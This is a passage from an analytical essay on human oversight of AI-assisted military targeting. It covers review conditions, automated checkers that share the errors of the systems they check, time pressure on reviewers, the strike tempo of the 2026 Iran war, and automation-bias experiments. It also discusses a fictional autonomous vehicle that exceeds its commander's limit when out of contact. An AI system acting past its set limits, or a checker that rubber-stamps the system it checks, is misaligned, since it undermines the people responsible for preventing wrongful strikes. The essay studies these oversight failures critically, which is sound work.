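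Human Rights Watch also warns that an officer may make legal judgements based on an account of events that the officer cannot check. This is partly a technical problem, since nobody can fully explain how certain models reach their results. But much of it comes from secrecy, missing documents, poor training and lack of time, which armed forces could reduce without any advance in AI.

Taken together, these arguments suggest five conditions for a review that amounts to more than nominal approval:

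1. The reviewer has enough time for the target, given everything else in the queue.
2. The reviewer can consult information that did not come from the same model, such as the original image or an observer's report.
3. The reviewer knows what kinds of mistakes the system makes, and in what conditions nobody has tested it.
4. The reviewer can refuse or delay a target without suffering for it.
5. Reviewers do sometimes refuse, and they refuse bad targets more often than good ones.

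Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. An officer could study the folder on the warehouse for a whole day and still not find the mistake if every page relies on the same wrong label. An officer who suspects the mistake may still approve if refusals count against them at the next promotion. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026), therefore asks for authority and institutional support as well as training and time.

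The fifth condition is evidence that the other four are working. None of these writers lists it, but it follows from the fail-safe role, since a check that never stops anything has prevented no mistakes. The number of refusals can mislead, though. If ten of 100 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who refuses ten at random will, on average, stop one bad proposal and nine good ones. The 10 per cent refusal rate would look healthy even though the review was worthless. A week without refusals might mean only that the analysts did their work well. The number of refusals is therefore useful only alongside some measure of how many proposals were wrong.

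### Whether the standard is too vague or too strict

Human Rights Watch complained that nobody has settled how much human judgment is enough to meet the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The same complaint can be made about meaningful human control. DiNapoli replies that law often uses open-ended standards. The law of war requires "all feasible precautions", and negligence law requires the care a reasonable person would have taken. Such standards become more precise as people apply them.

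That is only partly convincing. Courts worked out what "reasonable" means through a long series of public cases about particular accidents, whereas armed forces classify most of their targeting records and few strikes reach a court. By DiNapoli's own definition, control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", which any commander could already claim to do. The five conditions are easier to check, because an inspector with access to the records could count the minutes spent on each target, the sources consulted and the refusals. The inspector would still have to decide how many minutes are enough, and Kozlovski concedes that the philosophical account is deliberately vague about how much a person must understand.

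Defenders of current practice can also object that no human staff ever met the standard. The general who approved targets in Iraq in 2003 did not have the "full contextual and situational awareness" of each one that the robot arms control committee would require. DiNapoli answers a related objection, that people can't process as much data as machines, by comparing the person in control to a conductor, who does not have to play every instrument. But an officer with a one-line summary can't detect errors the way a conductor can hear a wrong note.

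A better answer is that the conditions apply to everyone involved in choosing the target, not just the commander. Tracing requires at least one person who understands, but that person need not be senior. In 2003 it could have been an analyst several ranks below the general. On this reading, the standard requires no more of commanders than in the past, as long as someone still does the checking they used to rely on.

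The objection still has some force. Older staffs were often rushed too, and their officers also had careers to protect. None of these critics shows that such staffs made fewer mistakes than a hurried officer with good software would. If the faster process killed fewer civilians, insisting on long deliberation could cost lives. The critics' best reply is that somebody has to notice if the software stops being reliable, for example when the enemy changes its vehicles or a contractor replaces the model. That reply holds only if reviewers with the time, information and authority do catch such failures.

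## The views that place control before the approval or in machine checks

The Pentagon and its critics argue about whether the officer who approves a strike does enough. Other writers think this focus is mistaken. Some hold that people exercise control earlier, when they plan a campaign, draw up target lists and write the rules of engagement. Others regard people as the weak part of any review, and would have software check the evidence, or even act alone when there are only seconds to decide.

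### A pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, described a routine bombing mission in a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons*. An F-16 pilot has orders to hit a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aimpoints, an estimate of civilian harm and a weather forecast. The pilot flies to within range, a computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. In such weather the pilot typically never sees the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence or consider the law during the flight, and may not have to ask for permission to strike if the expected risk to civilians is low.

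This pilot resembles the person in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof accepts that people could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, but she thinks the question is about the wrong person. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander approved the compound as a target before take-off, and before anyone had considered which weapon to use. She calls this "distributed control" and wants to know how the armed force as a whole secures it. She also warns that diplomats tend to assume that the crews of ordinary aircraft already have meaningful control, and that new rules based on this mistake could weaken existing law.

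Later work considered still more people and decisions. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) traces how strategic, operational and tactical decisions influence one another. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, and extends the inquiry to the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who allowed it to strike in remote areas.

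A commander who accepted this view would focus less on the final signature and more on the work behind it. The commander would decide who may validate targets, which kinds of target must be vetted, and how many people check them. The commander would not reopen every target folder, but would have to know that someone had examined each target properly.

Ekelhof's account of how armed forces work is convincing, and it explains why a quick final approval need not be alarming. But it doesn't show that the earlier decisions were good, because everyone in a long chain can assume that someone else checked the target. She was also writing in 2018, before software let much smaller staffs do the same work, which leaves fewer people to question a mistake.

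### Commanding a machine through intent and limits

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the word "control". They think it implies constant supervision, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO. A leader states the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the risk worth taking, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared instructions given to a weapon in advance with the directives patients write about their future medical care.

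The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional rescue. A driverless vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to surgery, and it offers the commander three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure rises, and to notify the commander if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back, which soldiers call a back-brief. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without contact, and the commander approves afterwards.

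Commanders would therefore have to set out the purpose, the limits and the events that require a report, and listen to the back-brief. They would have to use only systems that testers had certified for the kind of mission they were planning, and train with them beforehand to learn their weaknesses. These duties are far more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and an inspector could check whether a commander had carried them out.

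Hepworth and colleagues say the approach suits all military AI, but their example is a rescue, where mistakes matter less than in an attack. They treat the detour as a success because it served the commander's purpose, although it broke the commander's limit. If the limit had been the edge of the area in which a weapon could attack, approval afterwards would have done very little good. The back-brief is also weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a soldier. A system can repeat an order correctly and still apply it badly, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers measure how well people understand machines but have no agreed definition of what it would mean for a machine to understand an order, let alone a measure of it.

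### Extending the commander's will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and argues that people can control a weapon that nobody supervises. He compares it to a thermostat, which lets a person control a room's temperature even though it cannot respond to any of that person's reasons, such as a sick visitor who needs warmth. Wood therefore rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. He says the law does not require this of weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, had similarly argued that the law governs the effects of decisions to attack, and that humans have to judge when a particular system is fit to use.

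Wood places control in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where people set the rules that a weapon follows, rather than in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. The person deploying it can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night when farmers are at home, and set it to switch off after an hour. They can also load a list of markings it must not attack, or require several sensors to agree, so that any one of them can block a strike.

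If the weapon destroys a bulldozer despite all this, Wood still holds the deployer responsible. He compares the deployer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are shooting from, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not everything that follows. When a system extends someone's will in this way, that person remains responsible, provided that they are competent and can reasonably foresee what the system will do. Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that users act in good faith.

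Wood reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about decision support, the category that includes software like Maven, and calls it the typical "will-offloading" system. Someone deploying the anti-tank weapon has to think through the engagement first, whereas an officer using decision support starts thinking only after seeing a recommendation, which shapes what the officer considers. An officer who merely defers to the recommendation is no longer making a moral choice, even though they give the order. On this account, a person who deploys the weapon and then stays outside the loop can have more control than an officer in the loop who approves a recommendation.

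Wood considers the reply that a senior officer also sets parameters for the targets that decision support nominates. He answers that this is different in kind, because the system still produces the decision before the human is involved. That distinction seems too sharp, and he allows that design and training make a difference. Suppose a commander writes down, before seeing any list, what evidence is enough to identify a building as a missile store, how recent that evidence must be and which mistakes the model tends to make. That commander has done much the same thinking as the person deploying the anti-tank weapon. Wood's argument could cover decision support, but only where someone has done that thinking.

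Another defence of advance control applies less well to current software. In the ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), McFarland argued that a weapon's software carries out decision processes that humans ultimately defined. That is true of a program whose rules someone wrote line by line, but a trained model can follow a rule that nobody wrote. One model classified dogs by the snow around them. Its developers chose the pictures and the training method, and discovered the rule later.

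### A false record that meets every limit

All these accounts face the same difficulty when the information is wrong. Suppose the commander permits attacks only on missile stores that are at least 500 metres from any home, have two intelligence reports on file and are not on the no-strike list. The grain store from the earlier example, which the files list as a missile store, could meet all these conditions. The commander's limits apply to the building's record, which is consistent but wrong. Drafting the limits better would not help, because the commander does not know to guard against this case.

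Advance limits work well when people know what kind of mistake to expect. Wood's deployer knows about the bulldozers and can keep the weapon away from them. The weapon also senses the vehicle in front of it, whereas targeting staff may rely on a file that is years old. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

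One limit that would help with the grain store is for the commander to forbid any attack unless an analyst who has not seen the label has looked at a recent image and said what the building appears to be. In practice, though, this requires a new review close to the time of the strike, which is the kind of check that advance control was meant to make less important.

### The case for machine checking

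Supporters of machine checking start their case with the failures of human reviewers. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that US military reviewers of civilian deaths dropped an inquiry into a claim that 30 people had died in Siha, a neighbourhood of Mosul, because they could not find a place of that name. New York Times reporters quickly found it on Google Maps, spelled "Sihah". Even simple software can check all near-identical spellings every time.

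The best argument for machine checks is that they can run even when nobody suspects a problem. Optional vetting and the satellite-image comparison that Albergotti describes both depend on someone suspecting one, and a reviewer whose pictures are all old has little reason to. A program could run the comparison on every target every night, looking for new walls, playgrounds or changes in traffic and checking the results against public maps, business listings and school registers. No team of analysts could do this for thousands of targets, and the program would apply the same test to each one. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that flags anomalies for a person to examine. Such a comparison might have flagged the school in Minab, since recent satellite images showed play areas and sports fields, according to the Asser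 Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

The benefits of machine checks are so far mostly unproven. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the introduction of Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But Maven helps find targets, while a dedicated checker would look for reasons to reject them, so the finding is weak evidence of what such a checker could do.

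Some philosophers would go beyond flagging. Wood cites work by Fritz that defends deferring to highly reliable decision support. The reasoning is that if the program is usually right when it and an officer disagree, letting the officer overrule it will make decisions worse on average. Higher overall accuracy is not enough to show that the program is usually right in those cases, because the officer may be better at them.

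The two kinds of error also have different consequences. An officer who wrongly stops a strike on an old warehouse usually loses some time, while one who wrongly allows it may kill people. A force could therefore require both the officer and the checker to pass a strike, so that either could stop it. The force would miss some good targets, but it would keep the program's advantage in scale without letting the program approve attacks alone.

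### Acting alone against missiles

Missile defence is a stronger case for taking people out of the decision. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, and a person asked to approve each interception would add delay and hardly any information. Wood notes that many anti-missile systems, and the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire, already work without a human in or on the loop. A rule requiring direct human control over every attack would forbid them. Some human decisions in combat are almost as fast. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft that is beyond visual range and known only through instruments. The article counts the pilot's decision as meaningful human control.

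These arguments are persuasive for missiles because radar can measure an object's current speed and path, and a crew can decide beforehand when the danger justifies automatic fire. Even so, forces using Patriot and Aegis air defences have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. A warehouse is a much harder case because a program has to infer its purpose from appearances and records.

### When the checker shares the error

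A checking program's overall accuracy can be badly misleading. If 10 targets out of 1,000 are wrong, a checker that passes all 1,000 is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every error. The important measure is how often it flags a wrong recommendation, which depends on whether it tends to fail on the same targets as the program that recommends them.

Suppose the program that recommended the grain store as a target took the label "missile store" from the target database, and the checker consults the same database. The checker will find that the coordinates agree and the category is on the permitted list. It can catch a typing error or a contradiction between two entries, but not a false entry that agrees with all the others. The officer may then take the two programs' support for the strike as independent confirmation, although both rely on the same old record. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled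 Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related point that AI can amplify and institutionalise existing failures. The Maven Smart System can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

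A different model used for the check may read an image better, but it cannot find a playground built after the photograph was taken. Defenders of machine checks therefore want sources that do not come from the target database, such as new satellite images and public maps. But a public map may copy an old one, and an enemy could label a barracks as a clinic. That label would protect the barracks if it removed the target automatically, but only delay an attack if it sent the target to a human reviewer.

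The other reply is that machine checks let people concentrate on the doubtful cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers have 40 hours in total. If they divide the time evenly, each target gets less than two and a half minutes. If a checker flags 80 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the sound ones, it flags 65 in all, 16 of them wrong, and the reviewers can spend about 37 minutes on each flagged target. Four wrong targets get past the checker, but the reviewers have a serious chance of catching the other 16.

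The result changes if the checker relies on the same data as the system it checks. If 15 of the 20 mistakes come from shared records, the checker may miss all 15. If it catches four of the other five, 16 wrong targets go through without close human review. With better sources, the reviewers might have done better by spreading their time evenly, even at two and a half minutes per target.

Someone therefore has to judge how well the automated checker works. A commander who relies on one has to decide which sources it uses and how readily it flags a target, and must resist raising the threshold in a busy week to shorten the queue. Someone also has to examine targets that the checker did not flag. In the example with shared data, about four in ten random samples of 50 unflagged targets would contain no wrong ones, so a single audit that finds none is weak evidence that the checker works. Auditors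 who consult only the target database would probably miss the same false records as the checker, however many targets they examined.

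## How long reviewers have and who sets the pace

However a force divides its checks between people and programs, the people must finish their share within the decision window, the time between a recommendation's arrival and the deadline for accepting or refusing it. Software can shorten this window without changing the approval step.

### How the approver becomes the slowest step

Suppose a targeting cell takes four hours to find a target, identify it and match a weapon to it. Its senior officer then spends 30 minutes reviewing the result. The review is a ninth of the process, so nobody minds it. Then new software cuts the four hours to ten minutes. The review still takes 30 minutes, but that is now three quarters of the process, and anyone who wants faster strikes will try to shorten the review first. The cell can also now propose six targets an hour, but the officer can review only two,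 so the backlog grows by four every hour.

The officer can ask for more reviewers, tell the cell to slow down, let the backlog grow, or spend less time on each target. Spending less time is easiest because it needs no permission and causes no visible delay.

The early steps have sped up in a similar way in US exercises. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI helped cut decision-making in a 2021 bombing exercise from as long as five hours to one hour and improved accuracy.

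The faster tempo also put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly", according to Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the British defence think tank RUSI, in a comment republished as *AI at war in Iran* (2026). Commanders can pass this pressure on to reviewers. Amoroso and colleagues, drawing on press reports about Gaza, describe superiors who expected reviewers to match the software's pace and judged them by their output.

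Planning air missions may soon take less time as well. American staffs need 72 hours to plan and coordinate a day's missions, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) proposes using AI to make that much shorter while keeping human judgement. Some of the time is wasted collecting data from slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep. But the 72 hours also give staffs time to reconsider, as in the fresh look at deliberate targets that Albergotti's sources described, in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A force that planned its air missions in a single day would have to fit this second look into a few hours, or do it before planning began.

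### What the published figures count

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March 2026 that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. He called the operation the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against those targets, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Hundreds of the targets were preplanned. The figure measures how quickly US forces could carry out strikes, not how quickly anyone approved them, because an officer could have validated a target years before a missile hit it.

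*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. AI did not find 1,000 new targets in a day, but software that ranks known targets can still increase the pace because it helps planners attack more of them at once.

Later totals of targets often appear with the wrong date. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, put the count at 13,000 after one month, but figures from US Central Command (CENTCOM) rose a little more slowly. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gave about 6,000. The total had passed 12,300 by 1 April, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), and reached 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The average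 was about 460 targets a day for the first 13 days and 280 a day for the next 25.

Caine said in April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*) and that US forces "immediately addressed" them (Free Press Journal, *US hits over 13000 targets, 13 American troops killed in Iran war*). The dynamic targets averaged about 105 a day, though they probably came in bursts. The other 9,000 or so were presumably deliberate targets, which reviewers could in principle have examined at leisure, but Caine did not say how recently anyone had examined them. All these totals count only targets that US forces struck, so they leave out every proposal that a reviewer refused.

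The best-known figure on staffing comes from exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the series, called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole process, from finding possible targets and filtering out unlawful ones to assigning the rest to firing units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Roughly 20 people matched the 2003 Iraq war cell, which had 2,000 supporting staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022.

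A hundredfold saving in labour is remarkable, even if the comparison is generous to the smaller cell. It counts only that cell's 20 members but includes everyone whose work benefited the larger one, and some of those 2,000 people may have done jobs that satellites and contractors now do for both. Practice targets also have no civilians living nearby, so an exercise can show that 20 people process targets as fast as a much larger staff, but not that they notice as many mistakes.

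One episode suggests that a small team can catch faults. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The exercises made this easy because developers attended them and updated the software in 90-day cycles. Army leaders hope units will work much faster, making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

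### Minutes, reviewers and missed errors

The calculations below are illustrative. They use the 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran and the army's hourly goal, but the number of reviewers, the length of a review and the error rates are assumptions. The table shows how much time one person would have for each target if they had to approve all of them.

| Targets | Time available to one approver | Time for each target |
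|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 hour | under 4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 500 | 24 hours | just under 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | two weeks at 12 hours a day | about 10 minutes |

The third row is Arquilla's (2026) estimate for the opening weeks in Iran, from *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, called it "a terrible rush" for the person giving final approval. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing intelligence. Neither measured the review time. Arquilla's division assumes that one person, working around the clock, considers every target on the day of the strike. Several officers could have shared the work, and much of it could have happened earlier. The last row may be more accurate for a planned target.

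The same 1,000 targets can also show how many reviewers a force needs if it leaves the work until the day itself:

*reviewers needed at once = targets arriving per hour × hours per review*

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them takes 21 people working around the clock, or 42 people in 12-hour shifts. The whole targeting cell in the army's exercises had about 20 members, and most of them had other jobs. Even 21 reviewers at a time is too few in practice, because it leaves no spare capacity. If 60 targets arrive in one hour and 24 in the next, the reviewers start the second hour with a backlog, which they can clear only because fewer targets arrive in that hour.

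With ten reviewers, about 520 targets would still be waiting at the end of the day. The force could strike fewer targets or cut each review from 30 minutes to about 14. If the strikes go ahead on schedule and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviews get shorter even if nobody orders it.

What a shorter review costs depends on how many mistakes it misses:

*expected wrongful approvals = N × p × (1 − d)*

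Here N is the number of targets, p is the share that are wrong, and d is the chance that the review catches a wrong one. If 1 per cent of 1,000 targets are wrong, ten wrong targets reach the reviewers. A careful review that catches nine in ten (d = 0.9) lets one through. If haste lowers d to 0.5, five get through. With 13,000 targets, the same change raises the number that get through from 13 to 65.

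Better software could make up for this by lowering p. To return to one wrongful approval per 1,000 targets with d at 0.5, the software would have to cut the share of wrong targets from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. So more accurate software does not guarantee fewer mistakes if reviewers have less time.

The formula's average holds even when many errors share a cause, but such errors come in clusters, so a week with few errors is weak evidence that the next will also have few. If one outdated database supplies most of the wrong targets, a force may strike hundreds of targets elsewhere without a mistake, then make several as soon as it starts striking the area that the database covers.

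Time is only one influence on d, and experiments are needed to measure its effect. Software can raise d even at high speed if it brings in new information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that Palantir engineers demonstrated, which scans reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. There is so much of this material, and targeting moves so fast, that people would find it very hard to search by hand. A demonstration by the seller does not show how many civilians the tool would find in a real war, but searching for them is a good use of the time that automation saves.

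A force can estimate p and d only if it investigates what it hit. Without those checks, commanders know exactly how fast they are striking but have to guess at the errors. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI and autonomy at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could speed up this type of error. He cared less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

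### When the threat sets the pace

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why reviewers run short of time. The scarcity of time is "inherent" when the situation itself causes it, and "induced" when the reviewers' own side causes it by demanding that people keep up with the software.

Their example of inherently scarce time is nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time a government has to detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real and choose a response. Supporters of AI hope that software will recognise a launch sooner and leave leaders more time to decide.

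Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain much. Even an accurate detector makes rare mistakes, perhaps including some that no human observer would make, and its developers may be unable to explain how it reached its result. With so much at stake, officers would have to check the alarm by other means. If the software saves three minutes and the check takes five, leaders lose two minutes. Because real nuclear attacks are so rare, nearly all the alarms from even a very good detector would be false.

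Their argument is strongest if officers check alarms less now than they would with AI. If they already spend five minutes confirming every alarm from radar and satellites, software that raises the same alarm three minutes earlier gives them three more minutes. The gain disappears only if the AI's output needs extra checking. It probably will, at least at first, because officers would have no experience of how it fails in a real crisis.

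Ordinary missile defence leaves even less time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s. A commander cannot give a crew another ten minutes for each missile, because the enemy has already fired it.

### When commanders set the pace

The opening attack on Iran was different because the United States could choose its timing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 2 March, "We set the terms of this war, from start to finish," and Caine described a force able to project power "at the time and place of our nation's choosing" (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). US forces had spent the previous 30 days moving into position. Working 12 hours a day for 30 days, one person could spend more than 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and ten people could spend over three and a half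 hours on each between them.

Hegseth overstated how free the choice was. Caine told the same briefing that the attack began in daylight because of a "trigger event" carried out by Israeli forces, so the exact hour depended on an opportunity. There is also good reason to hit many targets at once, because if a commander spreads 1,000 strikes over ten days, the enemy will move its launchers and hide its commanders after the first. But a force can still review its targets for months and then attack them all in one night. If it hasn't done so, it is responsible for the shortage of review time that night.

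Dynamic targets are harder to classify. A missile crew preparing to fire leaves reviewers little time, whoever started the war. An empty lorry that a pilot notices on the way home leaves little time only because the aircraft is short of fuel and still has a bomb. Caine's figure of 4,000 combines both kinds. Targets like the missile crew become more common once a war has begun, because an enemy under attack shoots back. A government that chooses when to start a war therefore causes some of the emergencies its reviewers later face.

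One way to tell the two kinds of scarcity apart is to ask what would happen if review took another hour. If the enemy could use that hour to kill someone, the time pressure comes from the threat. If the delay would only lower the number of strikes in the evening report, the commander has set the pace and can change it. Some reformers want a minimum decision time, which would be far easier to impose on strikes where the commander sets the pace.

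Pentagon policy, by contrast, favors speed. In his AI strategy for the Department of War, dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to manage cycle time as a decisive variable. He added that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning roughly that slow adoption is more dangerous than AI that does not behave quite as intended. Much of the memo concerns how fast the department buys and installs software, and quick updates can make targeting safer by fixing known faults.

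But the memo also covers operations. Hegseth ordered "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven leading projects, with monthly reports to his deputy. One project is to develop AI agents for decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also asked for measures of how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. He did not ask for a count of wrongful approvals or of the minutes reviewers spend on a target. If a project leader speeds up strikes by shortening the review, the monthly report will show an improvement.

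### Whether speed won anything in Iran

The opening of the war fits fairly well with the popular version of John Boyd's theory, in which the faster side wins. By the time Caine spoke, about 57 hours after the first strikes, US forces had established local air superiority, which made every later mission safer. Speed matters most against weapons that are still firing. A launcher that fires two missiles a day will fire eight more if it survives another four days.

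The best defence of a fast pace is The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force published in November 2026. She cites Admiral Cooper's claim that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. She also cites the general in charge of Air Force special operations, who said AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Such warnings can go out with far less review than strikes, because a crew that turns away from a false warning loses some time and fuel, while an officer who approves a false target may kill people. Brennan also argues that speed is not enough by itself and that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

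According to Lopez, Caine said in April that US forces had destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems and sunk more than 90 per cent of its regular fleet. Hegseth said that the military had achieved "every single objective on plan, on schedule" and that Iran could no longer build missiles. Both men were assessing their own side's campaign, just after a ceasefire that they wanted to present as a victory.

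Events since then have been much less favourable. Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had met none of his stated goals by June. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. In late November, O'Connor found that Iran was still striking at the US military in the region and at the few oil tankers that risked using the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Feldstein told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". They counted the targets they struck and paid too little attention to whether the strikes served America's wider aims.

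Feldstein is right that a count of destroyed targets is a poor measure of success, but the war does not prove that speed was useless. The United States also failed to win decisively in Korea and Vietnam, where it had overwhelming firepower and no AI, so the problem may be what its leaders expected bombing to achieve. A slower campaign might have ended in the same deadlock, with more American aircraft lost and more Iranian missiles hitting Gulf cities.

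The exhausted list is better evidence of what the extra speed was worth. Iran had a limited number of targets that the US military knew about and wanted to hit. At half the average pace, US forces would have reached 13,000 in 76 days instead of 38. The confrontation was still going on after nearly nine months, so it is hard to argue that saving 38 days decided it. The time saved may have mattered a great deal for launchers and air defences, but US forces could still have struck those first while reviewers took longer over everything else.

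Hegseth's own account includes strikes of this less urgent kind. On 7 April, just before the ceasefire, US forces carried out more than 800 strikes that he said completed the destruction of Iran's defence industry. Factories don't move, so reviewers could have started checking the files on these ones when the war began, more than five weeks earlier, even though the ceasefire may have created a real deadline for bombing them.

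## What experiments show about people who approve machine recommendations

Armed forces rarely publish how often their reviewers catch a bad recommendation. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record which advice they accept.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares their answers with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education, from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures, then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten more, in which some features were partly or wholly hidden. After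 most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

They sorted the responses to AI advice into four groups:

| | AI advice was right | AI advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person switched to it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Person did not switch | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

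Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or reject a machine's output even when it is good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term for people who choose a human forecaster over a formula that forecasts better. A reviewer could avoid automation bias by refusing every recommendation, so a useful measure has to count both bad recommendations accepted and good ones rejected. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines good reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

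In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimated that wrong advice misled cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

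The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from advisers with "extensive testing and training", but after only 4.6 per cent from advisers still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). A commander would want officers to care about test results, although in this experiment the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

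Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, but accept that they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI did not predict who made errors after they controlled for group. The cadets were also volunteers, took the test three years later and were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians and 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five pictures are a crude test of skill.

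The evidence for algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report a rate of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the AI. They also appear to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, which makes about 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 the researchers counted. If so, anyone who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms.

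### What knowledge of AI changes

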